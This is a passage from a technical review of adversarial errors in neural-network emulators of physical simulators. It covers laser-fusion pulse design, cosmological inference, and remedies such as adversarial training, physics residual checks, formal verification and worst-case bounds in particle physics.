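An optimiser can exploit an emulator's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher uses an emulator to compare twenty equally good designs, and the emulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the design with the highest prediction will look about 3.7% better than it is. An optimiser that follows the emulator's gradients through hundreds of inputs could find much larger errors, because it uses the same information as a gradient attack.

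In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) analyse this risk for experiments in which lasers compress a small pellet of hydrogen fuel. How well the pellet implodes depends on how the power of the laser pulse varies over about three nanoseconds, which is called the pulse shape. A simulator called LILAC computes outcomes such as the energy yield from the pulse shape and the properties of the pellet. The team's emulator of LILAC predicts twelve outcomes from 256 numbers describing the pulse and five describing the pellet. They trained it on 70% of a million LILAC runs, and its average error was 1.4%.

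They then trained a second network to design a pulse, x, from the pellet's properties and the outcomes a researcher wants, m. The emulator predicts the pulse's outcomes, f(x), and training adjusts the design network to bring f(x) closer to m. Training therefore uses the emulator's gradients to search for pulses with the desired predicted outcomes.

The designs have to work in the simulator, however, and the miss there obeys

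‖S(x) − m‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − m‖ + ‖f(x) − S(x)‖.

The true miss is at most the apparent miss plus the emulator error at that pulse. If the emulator error is small everywhere the search goes, a pulse with a small apparent miss also has a small true miss. The search can fail by finding a pulse with a small apparent miss and a large emulator error. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues call this adversarial exploitation, and describe such a pulse as an adversarial example for the emulator. If the search brings the apparent miss to zero, the true miss is exactly the emulator error. A low average error on held-out pulses doesn't rule out a large error at the pulse the search finds.

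This could happen because the training pulses were generated from about a dozen parameters, while the design network can change all 256 numbers. As with the spikes in the heat exchanger's inputs, the training data barely constrain the emulator in the remaining directions. The team therefore also penalised designs for differing from known pulses and for using too much energy. Without the first penalty, the design network did not learn to produce physically possible pulses.

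They also tried optimising twelve pulse parameters directly against an emulator, without a design network. The search often ended at pulses unlike those in the training data, where the emulator's predictions were unreliable. So an unconstrained search can leave the region where an emulator works even with only a dozen inputs.

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues used LILAC to rerun designs from their two best networks. The emulator predicted that the designs would miss their targets by 1.93% for one network and 1.65% for the other, and in LILAC they missed by 2.07% and 2.01%. The true misses are slightly larger, as one would expect after a search, but the differences are too small to suggest that the search exploited the emulator's errors much.

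A harder test was to improve on 60 pulses that already performed well. For each one, the team asked for 10% more yield, generated 20 candidates, and kept the one with the highest predicted yield. The candidate also had to reach the 10% target according to the emulator, use no more energy than the original, and have a similar frequency spectrum. In LILAC, the designs from one network raised the yield by 17.74% on average, so most of the improvement was real. About eight of the 60 fell short of the target the emulator had predicted they would meet.

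The other network's designs improved the yield by only 2.79% on average. If the emulator had predicted gains of at least 10% for these designs too, it overestimated them by at least seven percentage points, several times its average error. But this network gives only one design per request, so it may sometimes have had no candidate that met the conditions. Comparing the predicted and simulated gain for each pulse would show whether the emulator overestimated the gains.

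The team also checked whether errors grow as designs become less like the training pulses, and found a modest rank correlation of 0.353. They measured error as the apparent miss, ‖f(x) − m‖², which would be small for a design that exploits the emulator, so the check can't detect exploitation. More usefully, the pulses generated for a group of unfamiliar pellets were on average no further from the training data than held-out pulses were. This suggests that the penalties kept the search close to the training data, at least for ordinary requests.

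### Inferring the early universe through an emulator

In *Bayesian Inference of Initial Conditions from Non-Linear Cosmic Structures using Field-Level Emulators*, Doeser, Jamieson and colleagues search through an emulator with far more inputs. They look for the initial conditions in a box 250 Mpc/h wide, described by 128³ (about 2.1 million) numbers. They generated the data, which are final densities, by running a full N-body simulation and adding random noise, so they know the true initial conditions.

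The sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs a very large number of predictions and gradients. The emulator takes 1.6 seconds to compute a prediction and 2.6 seconds to compute the gradients, while the N-body simulation takes about ten minutes on 128 processor cores and provides no gradients.

The team deliberately started the sampler with fluctuations at only three-tenths of their correct strength, so the emulator received inputs unlike its training data. The emulator's gradients still led the sampler to the right region within a few thousand steps, although the sampler needed tens of thousands more to settle. An emulator with badly wrong gradients in that part of the input space could easily have led the sampler in the wrong direction.

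A rough calculation suggests that requiring plausible initial conditions does little to keep the sampler away from adversarial inputs. Each of the 2.1 million numbers in the initial conditions has a variance of 1 under the prior, so a typical set has a length of about 1,448. Adding a change 1% as long, at right angles to it, lowers the log prior probability by about 105, which makes the input about 10⁴⁶ times less probable. But the misfit to the data is also summed over 2.1 million cells. If the predicted densities already match the data to within the noise, reducing the total squared misfit by just 0.01% raises the log-probability by the same 105. The sampler would therefore accept an input that is very improbable under the prior if an emulator error there improved the fit even slightly.

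The main protection is that an error attracts the sampler only if it brings the emulator's output closer to the data. An attacker can use an error in any direction, but most errors would worsen the fit, and the sampler moves away from those. The errors that could attract it are the ones that compensate for the emulator's usual shortcomings.

There are signs that this happened mildly. The emulator is least accurate at small scales, which carry most of the statistical weight. When the sampler adjusted the initial conditions to fit the small scales, slight errors appeared at large ones. The strength of the inferred fluctuations was within 5% of the truth at every scale, but the final densities matched the truth better than the initial conditions did. Doeser and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the emulator and the simulation. It is a milder version of the laser problem, where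 the search alters an input so that the emulator's output looks right.

The full N-body simulations they ran from the inferred initial conditions suggest that it did little harm. The match to the true haloes, mentioned earlier, held from about 10¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ solar masses (in units that include h). This is good evidence against the worry for this use, because a search over millions of free inputs, guided by an emulator's gradients, ended at initial conditions that also worked in the simulator.

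The test was favourable in some respects. The mock data came from the same N-body code, with the same settings, as the training simulations, and they gave the density of dark matter directly. A real survey maps galaxies and infers their distances from redshifts, which the galaxies' own motions alter. Scoggins and colleagues found that the original N-body emulator's velocity errors distort the power spectrum of such maps at wavelengths shorter than about 20 Mpc/h. They add that dark-matter simulations do not reliably predict galaxies' motions either, so the problem lies partly with the simulator.

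Doeser and Jasche (2026) found similar evidence in a smaller study, *Posterior Reliability of Neural Generative Models in High-Dimensional Field-Level Inference*. They trained a network to generate initial conditions on a 32³ grid. Their simulator, a simple approximation to gravity, was fast enough for them to sample the correct posterior for comparison. One version of the training pushed the network towards initial conditions that were highly probable according to an emulator of that simulator. When they evaluated the results with the simulator itself, this version's results were closer to the correct posterior than those of a version trained without the emulator.

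That search could also have exploited emulator errors, this time through 32,768 inputs, but it improved the results. However, the simple simulator is much easier to imitate than a full N-body code. The training also included samples from the correct posterior, which would have kept the network close to realistic initial conditions, much as the known pulses did in the laser study.

Cosmologists already rerun simulations from inferred initial conditions when the inference model is not a neural network. *The Manticore Project I* (2025) used an approximate gravity code to infer the initial conditions of the nearby universe, then ran fifty full N-body simulations from samples of those conditions, which it calls a strict test. A sampler can also exploit errors in a hand-written approximation. Doeser and colleagues expect the mismatch at large scales to be worse with such approximations than with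 their emulator, because the approximations are less accurate.

The computing time for a rerun depends on the size of the survey. A rerun of the 250 Mpc/h box takes ten minutes on 128 cores, or about 21 core-hours. *The Manticore Project II* (2026), which covers a much larger volume, needed about 650,000 processor-hours per rerun. When reruns take that long, a team can check a handful of final samples but not the thousands of steps that led to them.

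## Remedies and what each can guarantee

The usual defence in image recognition is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarially perturbed pictures with their original labels. The pictures need no new labels, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But altering a physical input changes the correct output to S(x+d), and computing that takes another run of the simulator.

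That is why Chen, Cao and Zhang considered the method impractical even for two-dimensional flows. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem is worse in three dimensions, where each simulation takes longer. Perturbing each of the N-body emulator's 1,757 training simulations once in each of 100 passes through the data would require 175,700 new simulations. At about 330 processor-hours each, that is about 58 million processor-hours.

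### Training on the old answer

One way around this is to keep the original output, S(x), as the target for the perturbed input. The target is then wrong by however much the perturbation changes the simulator's output, so the shortcut makes sense only if that output changes much less than the network's.

Two statisticians at Penn State, Zhang and Li (2022), in *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training*, used this shortcut on emulators of a clamped plate that bends under a load. The input is the stiffness of the material at 64 × 64 points. One emulator predicts how far each point moves, and the other predicts the stress. Each trained on 1,024 simulations to minimise

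0.8 × (error at x) + 0.2 × (error at x+d)

with both errors measured against S(x). The perturbation d is a single step along the gradient, recomputed as training goes on.

In the tests, the solver was run at every perturbed input, so the results measure emulator error. The table gives mean squared errors, and each attack targets the network in its row.

| Network | Ordinary inputs | Step along the gradient | Step along the gradient's signs |
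|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, undefended | 112 | 1,806 | 1,013 |
| Displacement, defended | 110 | 115 | 127 |
| Stress, undefended | 856 | 7,813 | 4,373 |
| Stress, defended | 729 | 803 | 855 |

The stronger attack made the undefended networks' errors, after taking square roots, three to four times larger, but increased the defended networks' errors by less than 10%. The defended networks were also slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs. Reusing the old targets probably did little harm because the plate's response depends on its stiffness over a wide area, and small changes at individual points largely average out. For turbulence predicted several turnover times ahead, reusing the old targets would train the network on wrong answers.

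An attack with many steps might still defeat this defence. Zhang and Li used only one-step attacks, and image classifiers trained against those sometimes resist them but still fail against attacks with many steps. If the error responded almost linearly, the step along the gradient should do more harm than the step along its signs, which has the same overall length. It did for the undefended networks, but the step along the signs did more harm to the defended ones. This suggests that the slope at x has become a poor guide to where the large errors are.

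The defence may still help users who face no attacker. Engineers often know a material's stiffness only roughly, so they run the emulator on many random variations of it to see how much the output varies. In such a test, both displacement networks predicted the average output to within about 0.1%. But the undefended network was much worse than the defended one at predicting how far individual outputs move when the input changes, and its range of values barely overlapped the solver's.

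In their 2022 workshop paper *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations*, Su, Kempe and colleagues used the same shortcut to make rollouts last longer. Developers of rollout emulators often add random noise to the training inputs so that the network learns to handle slightly wrong states. Su and colleagues replaced the random noise with a perturbation computed by ten rounds of gradient ascent. They trained on 24 simulations of a turbulent gas, reduced to a 32 × 32 grid, and tested on three more.

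When the turbulence died down without new energy, the networks trained on adversarial noise had lower errors early in the rollout, especially in the energy. When energy kept entering the gas, neither kind of noise made long rollouts stable, although adversarial noise helped somewhat more. This is weak evidence, because there were three test flows and the noise strengths were apparently chosen by their results on those flows.

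The perturbations were also very small. One version changed each grid value by at most 10⁻⁴, when the values typically vary by about 1. Such a small change keeps the old target almost correct, but it hardly prepares a network for its own mistakes. The U-Net of Dai and colleagues makes a 5% error in one step, which is about 500 times larger. Su and colleagues judged their networks by rollouts and did not attack them, so the study doesn't show whether the networks resist attack.

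### Using attacks to choose new simulations

Running the simulator on a few well-chosen inputs gives correct targets with a manageable amount of computation. Su and colleagues describe how Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues (2021) did this for networks that predict the energy of a molecule. Schwalbe-Koda's team trained several networks on the same data, searched for the arrangements of atoms on which their predictions disagreed most, and added those arrangements to the training data. The search needs no correct energies because it only compares the networks' predictions.

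For M networks with an average prediction f̄, the typical squared error splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σ (fᵢ − S)² = (f̄ − S)² + (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The search maximises the last term, the disagreement, and cannot detect the first term. If three networks predict 9, 10 and 11, their disagreement is the same whether the correct answer is 10 or 15. A search like this should work well for the stellar emulators that Gluck and colleagues studied, because those networks disagreed most where they were most wrong. It would probably work less well on the N-body emulator's transverse waves, because other networks trained on the same simulations could easily have the same error and so agree.

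In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues search for the most harmful inputs directly. They train a network on 50 simulations of the Burgers equation, attack it, run the solver on new inputs that resemble the successful attacks, and retrain. Each round adds 20 simulations, up to a total of 600. At first, at least 40% of each batch is ordinary smooth inputs. The program raises this share if accuracy on ordinary inputs gets worse, and lowers it if that accuracy is higher than needed.

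They combine this with a denoiser, a small network placed in front of the emulator. It compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, expands them back to 64, and mixes the result with the original input in a proportion set during training. The narrow middle layer is meant to have room for the physical signal but not for adversarial noise. The table compares five ways to use 600 simulations.

| Training method | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
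|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% of inputs with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoiser, ordinary inputs | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Simulations chosen by attack | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Simulations chosen by attack, with denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Every method had the same number of simulations, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and the choice of simulations clearly mattered. But the last figure, 0.83%, can't be the worst-case error for the same inputs that gave 1.21% without an attack. The attack may choose a bump of zero height, so the worst error for an input is at least as large as its error without an attack. Either the search missed the most harmful bumps, or the two errors come from different test inputs.

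The attack was also narrow. Each perturbation was a single bump of fixed width, so the search varied only its position and height, which a few hundred simulations can cover well. A bump this wide consists almost entirely of the five or so longest waves on the grid, while the ordinary inputs consist of the longest four. A filter against fine-grained noise would leave the bump nearly unchanged, so the denoiser probably helped in some other way, perhaps through its extra layers. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one equation with one training run per method, and used the same kind of attack in training and testing.

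The repair that made the turbulence rollouts last longer works on the same principle. Dai and colleagues trace the idea to DAGGER, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own actions led to. Here the solver is the expert. None of these methods gives a guarantee, because a network trained on the failures that one search found may still have failures that the search missed.

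### Correcting the emulator with real forces

Another approach keeps the equations of motion in the calculation and uses the network to make them easier to solve. Bartlett, Chiarenza and colleagues (2025), in *COmoving Computer Acceleration (COCA)*, do this for N-body simulations. They split each particle's displacement into three parts:

displacement = approximate theory + network's correction + remainder

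The theory is a standard approximation that works well on large scales. The network predicts most of what the theory misses. The program then calculates the remainder from the laws of physics. Leaving out constants and the expansion of the universe, its acceleration is

remainder″ = gravity − theory″ − network″

where two primes mark an acceleration, and the program computes gravity from the particles' actual positions.

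Suppose gravity gives a particle an acceleration of 10 units. The theory accounts for 7 and the network predicts another 2, so the remainder accelerates by 1. If the network had wrongly predicted −5, the remainder would accelerate by 8, and the total would still be 10. A bad prediction makes the remainder larger and harder to follow in a few steps, but it doesn't change the equation. In physicists' terms, the network supplies a moving frame of reference in which the particles are almost at rest.

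The simulation takes 20 steps. At each step, the program can either compute the gravitational forces and correct the particles' motion, or save time by letting the particles follow the predicted path. With no force calculations, the method is an ordinary emulator. With more force calculations and small enough steps, the result is mathematically guaranteed to approach that of the underlying gravity code. The guarantee covers only agreement with that code, here a relatively simple one that computes gravity on a grid.

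Bartlett and colleagues trained the network on 100 simulations of 64³ particles. Without force calculations, the power spectrum was wrong by more than 10% at wavelengths of about 6 Mpc/h. Ten force calculations, all at the end of the run, reduced that error to below 1%. They also trained a conventional emulator of particle displacements on the same simulations. COCA's errors in the power spectrum were four to five times smaller than this emulator's with eight force calculations, and 1.4 times smaller with four.

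They then tested the method outside its training range. All the training simulations had a matter density Ωₘ of 0.31 and a clumpiness σ₈ of 0.81. The test simulations had 0.35 and 0.90, along with other changes. The theory and the gravity calculation used the right values, but the network could not account for the new matter density. Without force calculations, the power spectrum was wrong by about 20% at 6 Mpc/h. Eight force calculations reduced the error to about 1%. Velocities improved as much, but only at wavelengths longer than about 10 Mpc/h.

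COCA gives up most of the emulator's speed. An equivalent simulation without the network took 61 seconds of processor time, and COCA with eight force calculations took about two-thirds of that. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that better software would make COCA 2.3 times faster than the simulation, compared with 18 times for the network alone. They expect larger speedups with more accurate gravity codes, where each force calculation takes longer.

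An adversarial input would be a harder test than a change of cosmology. The force calculations come at the end, so a run with eight of them is in effect an ordinary simulation that starts from the network's prediction at step 12, when the universe was about 60% of its present size. If an attacker found initial conditions for which that prediction is badly wrong, the last eight steps would compute forces correctly, but for particles that are in the wrong places. Computing forces at all 20 steps would remove this weakness, but the run would then take longer than a simulation with no network.

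Unlike with an ordinary emulator, a user can at least check for the problem by repeating the run with more force calculations. If runs with 8 and 12 force calculations give noticeably different results, the prediction at step 12 was probably poor.

COCA also avoids the N-body emulator's problem with transverse waves, because its network takes the initial density as input and a density field cannot represent such waves. Bartlett and colleagues chose density over displacements to save memory.

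### Checking a prediction against the equations

A prediction can also be tested against the equations without solving them. In Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, the emulators predict the steady flow of air around a wing. For a two-dimensional flow with velocity components u and v, conservation of mass requires

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

If the left-hand side is not zero for a predicted flow, air is appearing or disappearing somewhere in the prediction. This nonzero value is called the residual. Jabbary and Ghanavati compute the residuals for mass and momentum, add penalties for breaking the conditions at the wing's surface and far from the wing, and combine the result with a measure of the network's uncertainty to get a trust score.

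On 200 test flows, the residual was a useful warning of large errors. Given one prediction from the worst tenth and one from the rest, it ranked the worse one as less trustworthy 87% of the time. Combining the residual with the disagreement among five networks raised this to 90.5%. Discarding the least trusted tenth of the predictions by the combined score lowered the average error from 0.40% to 0.35%, about 91% of the improvement from discarding the tenth with the largest true errors. The residual check takes about a millisecond, compared with nearly four seconds for the prediction and 25 minutes on 16 cores for the original simulation. Running all five networks takes about ten seconds.

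The score only ranks predictions, so Jabbary and Ghanavati add error bars using split-conformal calibration. They set aside 100 simulations and divide each error by the networks' disagreement σ at that point. They then find the number q that exceeds 90% of these ratios and give every new prediction an error bar of ±qσ. Over 20 random choices of the 100 simulations, the error bars for pressure contained the correct value 89.9% of the time on average.

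This guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, but like a held-out test, it covers only inputs from the same population as the 100 calibration runs, not inputs chosen by an attacker. Even for typical inputs, it allows a tenth of the values to fall outside the error bars by any amount. With another measure of uncertainty, the error bars kept roughly their intended coverage in tests at unfamiliar flow speeds and wing angles. That is encouraging, but the method does not guarantee it.

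Could an attacker keep the residual small while making the prediction wrong? Jabbary and Ghanavati give an extreme example of a wrong flow that satisfies the equations. Air that moves everywhere at the same speed, straight through the wing, has a residual of exactly zero for mass and momentum. Their separate check at the surface would catch this one, because real air is at rest there. More generally, for a small error e in the predicted flow, the residual is approximately

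r* + Le

where L describes how the residual responds to errors, and r* is the residual of the reference solution itself. The reference solution came from a finer and more complete calculation than the one used for the check, so r* is not zero. An error with Le = 0 is invisible to the check, and an error with Le = −r* makes a wrong flow look better than the right one.

An attacker would therefore search for inputs that produce a large emulator error but a small residual. It is an open question whether such inputs exist for a given network, since the attacker controls only the network's input. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested unfamiliar flows and shapes rather than inputs designed to evade the score, but one of their experiments shows that error and residual need not move together. When a second network improved the predictions over three rounds, the squared velocity error fell from 3.92 to 2.29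 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54.

For some simpler equations, a residual does give a guarantee that holds against any attacker. Take the Poisson equation, −∇²S = ρ, on a square with sides of length 1, and suppose the emulator gets the boundary values right. If its residual is r = −∇²f − ρ, subtracting one equation from the other gives −∇²(f − S) = r, and it follows that

‖f − S‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (2π²)

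A residual of 0.2 therefore means an error of at most about 0.01 for any input. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite similar bounds for other equations, where the error is at most the residual times a constant that reflects how strongly the system responds to disturbances. They could not use such a bound for their wings, because it requires the exact solution to have no residual. In a chaotic system over a long time, the constant would be too large for the bound to be useful.

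### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove or disprove a property of an emulator for all inputs at once. In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) use the fact that the Fourier part of an FNO is linear once training has fixed its weights, so on a fixed grid it can be written as a single matrix. The rest of their networks uses only weighted sums and the ReLU function, max(t, 0), so each whole network is a function made of linear pieces joined together.

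The program Z3 can analyze functions of this kind exactly. Baheri and Laguna Peralta used it to search a range of allowed inputs for one that makes a trained network break a physical rule. If Z3 proves that there is no such input, the rule holds across the whole range, including for inputs an attacker would choose. Any input it does find is one on which the network really breaks the rule.

One study tested ten networks on a one-dimensional equation for a substance that drifts, spreads out and decays. All ten broke the rule that the average amount of the substance must not rise by more than 0.05. The other rule was that no concentration may be negative if every starting value is at least 0.1. The solver Z3 proved that two networks obey this rule, found violations in five and ran out of time on three. A simple gradient-based attack found violations in those three as well.

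The networks had only 85 to 117 weights, while the N-body emulator has about 3.4 million. The two with proofs contained no ReLU, which makes them entirely linear. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 16 of them give up to 65,536 cases to rule out. Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a faster method that replaces the Fourier part with a constant. It handled networks with up to 3,249 weights, but its proofs apply to the simplified network, not the original.

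A successful proof of this kind guarantees little about emulator error, because a network that always predicted a concentration of zero would satisfy both rules. To prove a limit on ‖f − S‖ for every input, Z3 would also need an exact description of the simulator. That is feasible for the equation in this study if the speeds of drift, spreading and decay are fixed, because the simulator is then linear. It is not feasible for an N-body code, which computes nonlinear forces over thousands of steps.

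### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence that stops one attack may fail against an attacker who knows about the defence and changes how they search for adversarial inputs. This has happened repeatedly in image recognition, so a convincing test has to use attacks designed against the defended system.

Zhang and Li recomputed their one-step attacks on the defended networks. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues also searched again on each finished network, with the denoiser in place, but only for bumps of the kind used in training. Dai and colleagues came closer to the test needed, because they searched for the repaired network's own worst direction and used the solver for comparison, but their result covers only a single step and small disturbances. COCA and the NeuroForge trust score still need a test of this kind. For COCA, the attacker should look for initial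 conditions that spoil the prediction just before the first force calculation. For the trust score, the attack should reward a large error and penalise a high residual.

### What would work for astronomical emulators

For emulators with few inputs, the most practical remedy is to use an attack or an ensemble to choose which new simulations to run. For SE3D, 1,000 extra runs would take about three days on 60 processors and add less than 2% to the number of galaxies already simulated. GokuNEmu's builders can't add large simulations as freely. They could train several networks, run small simulations at the inputs where the networks disagree most, and run large ones only where the small ones reveal a problem. This would miss errors in the network that corrects the small simulations to match the large ones.

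Training these emulators to give the same output when an input changes slightly would be a mistake, because a small change in the neutrino mass, for example, should change the power spectrum. Conformal error bars would suit SE3D, which has about 4,900 unseen galaxies for calibration. GokuNEmu has only 21 large simulations in its wide region, too few for 99% conformal error bars, which need at least 99 calibration runs.

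The turbulence repair used 242 states. Running the same number of new simulations for the field-level N-body emulator would take about 80,000 processor-hours. That is 14% of what the original training set would take at the same rate, and far less than conventional adversarial training would take. Nobody knows whether 242 simulations would be enough, because the N-body emulator has many more inputs than the turbulence emulator and also has to work for different cosmologies.

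COCA fits most directly because its network has almost the same design. Cosmologists would have to train it to predict particle momenta at many times, give it the matter density, and connect it to a more accurate gravity code. Bartlett and colleagues plan the last two steps.

A residual check is harder to apply, because the original N-body emulator predicts only the final state. Almost any arrangement of particles is a possible final state, so the prediction alone would not violate any equation. Jamieson and colleagues later built a version that predicts positions and velocities at any time. One could differentiate its velocities to get each particle's acceleration and compare that with the gravity of all the other particles. Each check would need one force calculation, and a mismatch would reveal an error even at an input that no one has simulated.

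## What adversarial failures imply for scientific claims

None of these remedies proves that an emulator of cosmic structure is accurate for every input, so scientists still have to decide how much to trust results that depend on one. In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar argue that emulators will make scientists more likely to keep believing what they already expect.

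They imagine two cosmology experiments, each needing so many simulations that the team has to use an emulator. Experiment A finds the cosmological parameters that everyone expected. Experiment B finds a very surprising result about neutrino masses that conflicts with other measurements. A slight fault in the emulator might have caused B's anomaly, and repeating the analysis with the full simulator would show whether it did. The repeat would be extremely expensive for either experiment, but funders would be far more willing to pay for B's.

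The argument has three premises. An emulator does not reproduce the simulator exactly, so any result could be due to emulator error. Full simulations take too much computing time to repeat for every result. Scientists will repeat a surprising result before an expected one. If all three hold, scientists will find the emulator errors that produce surprising results and miss the errors that hide them.

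Suppose that 90 of 100 analyses should give the expected answer and 10 a surprising one, and that emulator error reverses one answer in ten in each group. Nine of the 90 then look surprising, and one of the 10 looks ordinary. If scientists rerun all 18 surprising analyses with the simulator, they correct the nine false alarms but never check the missed discovery. Selective checking cuts the number of wrong results from ten to one, but the remaining error favours the accepted theory.

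Hogg and Villar see no simple solution. Repeating every analysis with the simulator would remove the bias, but it would also make the emulator unnecessary.

### Does the argument need adversarial attacks?

Hogg and Villar support the first premise by citing Horowitz and Melchior's attack, which was on an inference network, not an emulator. Dai and colleagues have since provided better evidence by comparing a turbulence emulator with its solver on the same perturbed flows. But an attack isn't needed to show that emulators differ from simulators, because emulators make some error on every held-out test. It is harder to determine whether ordinary emulator error can change a scientific result.

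Cosmologists who study the first stars have tested this. Hydrogen in the early universe left a faint radio signal with an original wavelength of 21 centimetres. The signal's average strength over the sky depends on when stars formed and how much they heated the gas. Most programs that simulate the signal take minutes to hours per run, and a fit needs roughly 100,000 runs. A simpler program, ARES, takes seconds, so a team can run the whole fit once with ARES and once with an emulator, then compare the posteriors.

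Dorigo Jones, Rapetti and colleagues (2023), in *Validating posteriors obtained by an emulator when jointly-fitting mock data*, did this for a mock signal with eight known parameters. They trained the emulator on 24,000 ARES signals and fitted the mock signal together with mock counts of distant galaxies. When the noise was 50 or 250 millikelvin (radio astronomers express brightness as a temperature), the posteriors from the emulator and ARES agreed to within 1σ. At 10 and 25 millikelvin, fits with the emulator got two parameters wrong by about 3 to 4σ, while fits with ARES stayed within 1σ of the truth. Yet the emulator's average error on test signals was 1.25 millikelvin, or 5% of the noise in the 25-millikelvin case.

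Bevins, Gessey-Jones and Handley (2025), in *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators*, dispute that result. They used the same training signals but switched on two processing steps that the earlier team had left off, and they fitted the radio signal without the galaxy counts. Their emulator had an average error of 0.99 millikelvin. Even with noise of just 5 millikelvin, replacing ARES with the emulator moved no parameter's average by more than 0.69σ. They conclude that the concerns about emulators are "quantitatively unjustified".

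The two studies are hard to compare, partly because of the galaxy counts, as Bevins and colleagues note. They also note that some of the earlier posteriors look narrower than their own at the same noise level, and the same error is more sigmas when the posterior is narrower. But the two emulators' average errors differ by only about a fifth, while the errors in the inferred parameters differ several-fold. So a small average error on test signals doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred parameters, and the first premise requires no more than that.

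Attacks matter more for a further claim, that no finite number of tests can solve the problem. Hogg and Villar point out that cosmological simulations start from random initial conditions, which have far too many possible forms for tests to cover. This is a good argument about field-level emulators, but it is weaker for their own example, measuring neutrino masses. A team could do that with a parameter-level emulator such as GokuNEmu, which takes no initial conditions and has few enough inputs to test thoroughly if its errors change smoothly.

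Hogg and Villar also consider the objection that emulators may add nothing to the bias, because any analysis that needs a great many simulations takes too much computing to repeat, with or without an emulator. They reply first that emulators greatly widen the gap in computing time between an analysis and its verification. For example, repeating a fit made with the wind simulator SIROCCO takes about as much computing time as the original fit. If the original fit used the emulator, repeating it with the simulator takes at least 90,000 times as long.

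This is true, but the repeat takes no more computation than it would have without the emulator. The number of unverified results grows because the emulator makes the first analysis so much faster that teams can publish results they could never have obtained otherwise.

Their second reply is that verification also becomes more important, because the emulator only imitates the simulator. They again cite the attack on the inference network, but the 21-centimetre studies would support the reply just as well, since a fit that replaces the simulator with an approximation has an extra source of error, whether or not anyone can attack it.

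### A worst case as an upper bound

Particle physicists have suggested using attacks to put a limit on errors that nobody has identified. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, studied two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. The networks had to distinguish jets produced by Z bosons from the much more common jets produced by quarks and gluons. One network used four physical quantities, such as the jet's mass, while the other used the momentum and direction of up to 64 particles, about 200 numbers.

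Physicists train such networks on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. They check whether the simulation is good enough by comparing it with data in a control region, where they expect little signal. These comparisons usually cover one quantity at a time, so the simulation could be wrong about some combination of the 200 numbers without anyone noticing.

Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to distort the jets in the most harmful way it could find. It could change each particle's momentum by at most 2% and its direction by a similarly small amount, and it had to leave the mass and momentum of the background jets almost unchanged. The distortion reduced the significance of a discovery by about 25% for the network with 200 inputs and about 15% for the network with four. An experiment expecting a 5σ discovery with the 200-input network would get about 3.75σ, and the comparisons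 in the control region would still show good agreement.

They don't claim that real detectors distort jets like this. If the worst distortion does little harm, physicists can reasonably ignore the less harmful ones that might really occur. If it does a lot of harm, it gives only an upper bound on the real error, possibly a very loose one. The network with 200 inputs remained the better choice under attack. It normally multiplied the significance of a discovery by about 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the other network. Losses of 25% and 15%, respectively, would reduce these factors to about 1.9 and 1.3.

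The same reasoning applies to an emulator. Take all the inputs that an analysis might use, and let E_worst be the largest emulator error among them. Then

error in the analysis ≤ E_worst

error found by an attack ≤ E_worst

The two quantities on the left can differ by any amount, so a successful attack doesn't show that a published result is wrong. A failed attack is reassuring only if the search came close to E_worst. Nachman and Shimmin acknowledge that an attack gives only "a lower bound for the upper bound". In the heat-exchanger study, for example, a network that often withstood one search method nearly always failed against another. Emulator users can at least rerun the simulator at the worst input they find, whereas particle physicists have no perfect simulation of nature to compare with.

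*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) turns the upper bound into a procedure for deciding whether an analysis needs a larger error estimate. Its attack, CONSERVAttack, can change any single event by any amount, as long as the whole set of events keeps nearly the same distribution for each measured quantity and nearly the same correlations between pairs of quantities. For example, if one event's energy rises from 50 to 60 units and another's falls from 60 to 50, the distribution of energies stays exactly the same.

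On average over ten runs, an adversarial attack changed the predicted class of 89% of events for a network that looks for Higgs bosons using 30 quantities per event, and 67.5% for a network that separates two kinds of jets using 87 quantities. The usual comparisons between simulation and data would probably not have revealed the changes.

They then tried two defences on the Higgs network, testing them with attacks built against other networks of the same design. These attacks changed about 70% of an undefended network's predictions. Training on attacked events reduced this share to about 20%, and a separate network that learned to detect and remove attacked events reduced it to 5–8%.

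Bechtle and colleagues propose that a team compare the remaining share with the uncertainties it has already estimated from known physical causes. If the share is no larger, and the detector flags about as many real events as simulated ones, the team does not need to increase its uncertainty estimate. Otherwise, it should look for causes it has overlooked and increase the estimate if it finds none.

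The procedure is useful for finding problems, but the figure of 5% to 8% is not an upper bound. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and one that was might produce a much higher figure. Bechtle and colleagues started with attacks that used full knowledge of the network and found it very hard to build networks that could resist them. They consider the weaker attacks more realistic, because a flaw in a simulation would not be tailored to one particular network. That is a sensible reason to expect smaller errors in practice, but an upper bound also has to cover tailored attacks.

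The share of events that change class also can't be compared directly with a measurement's uncertainty. If a search expects 100 signal events among 10,000 background events, and 5% of the background is misclassified as signal, the search gains 500 false signal events.

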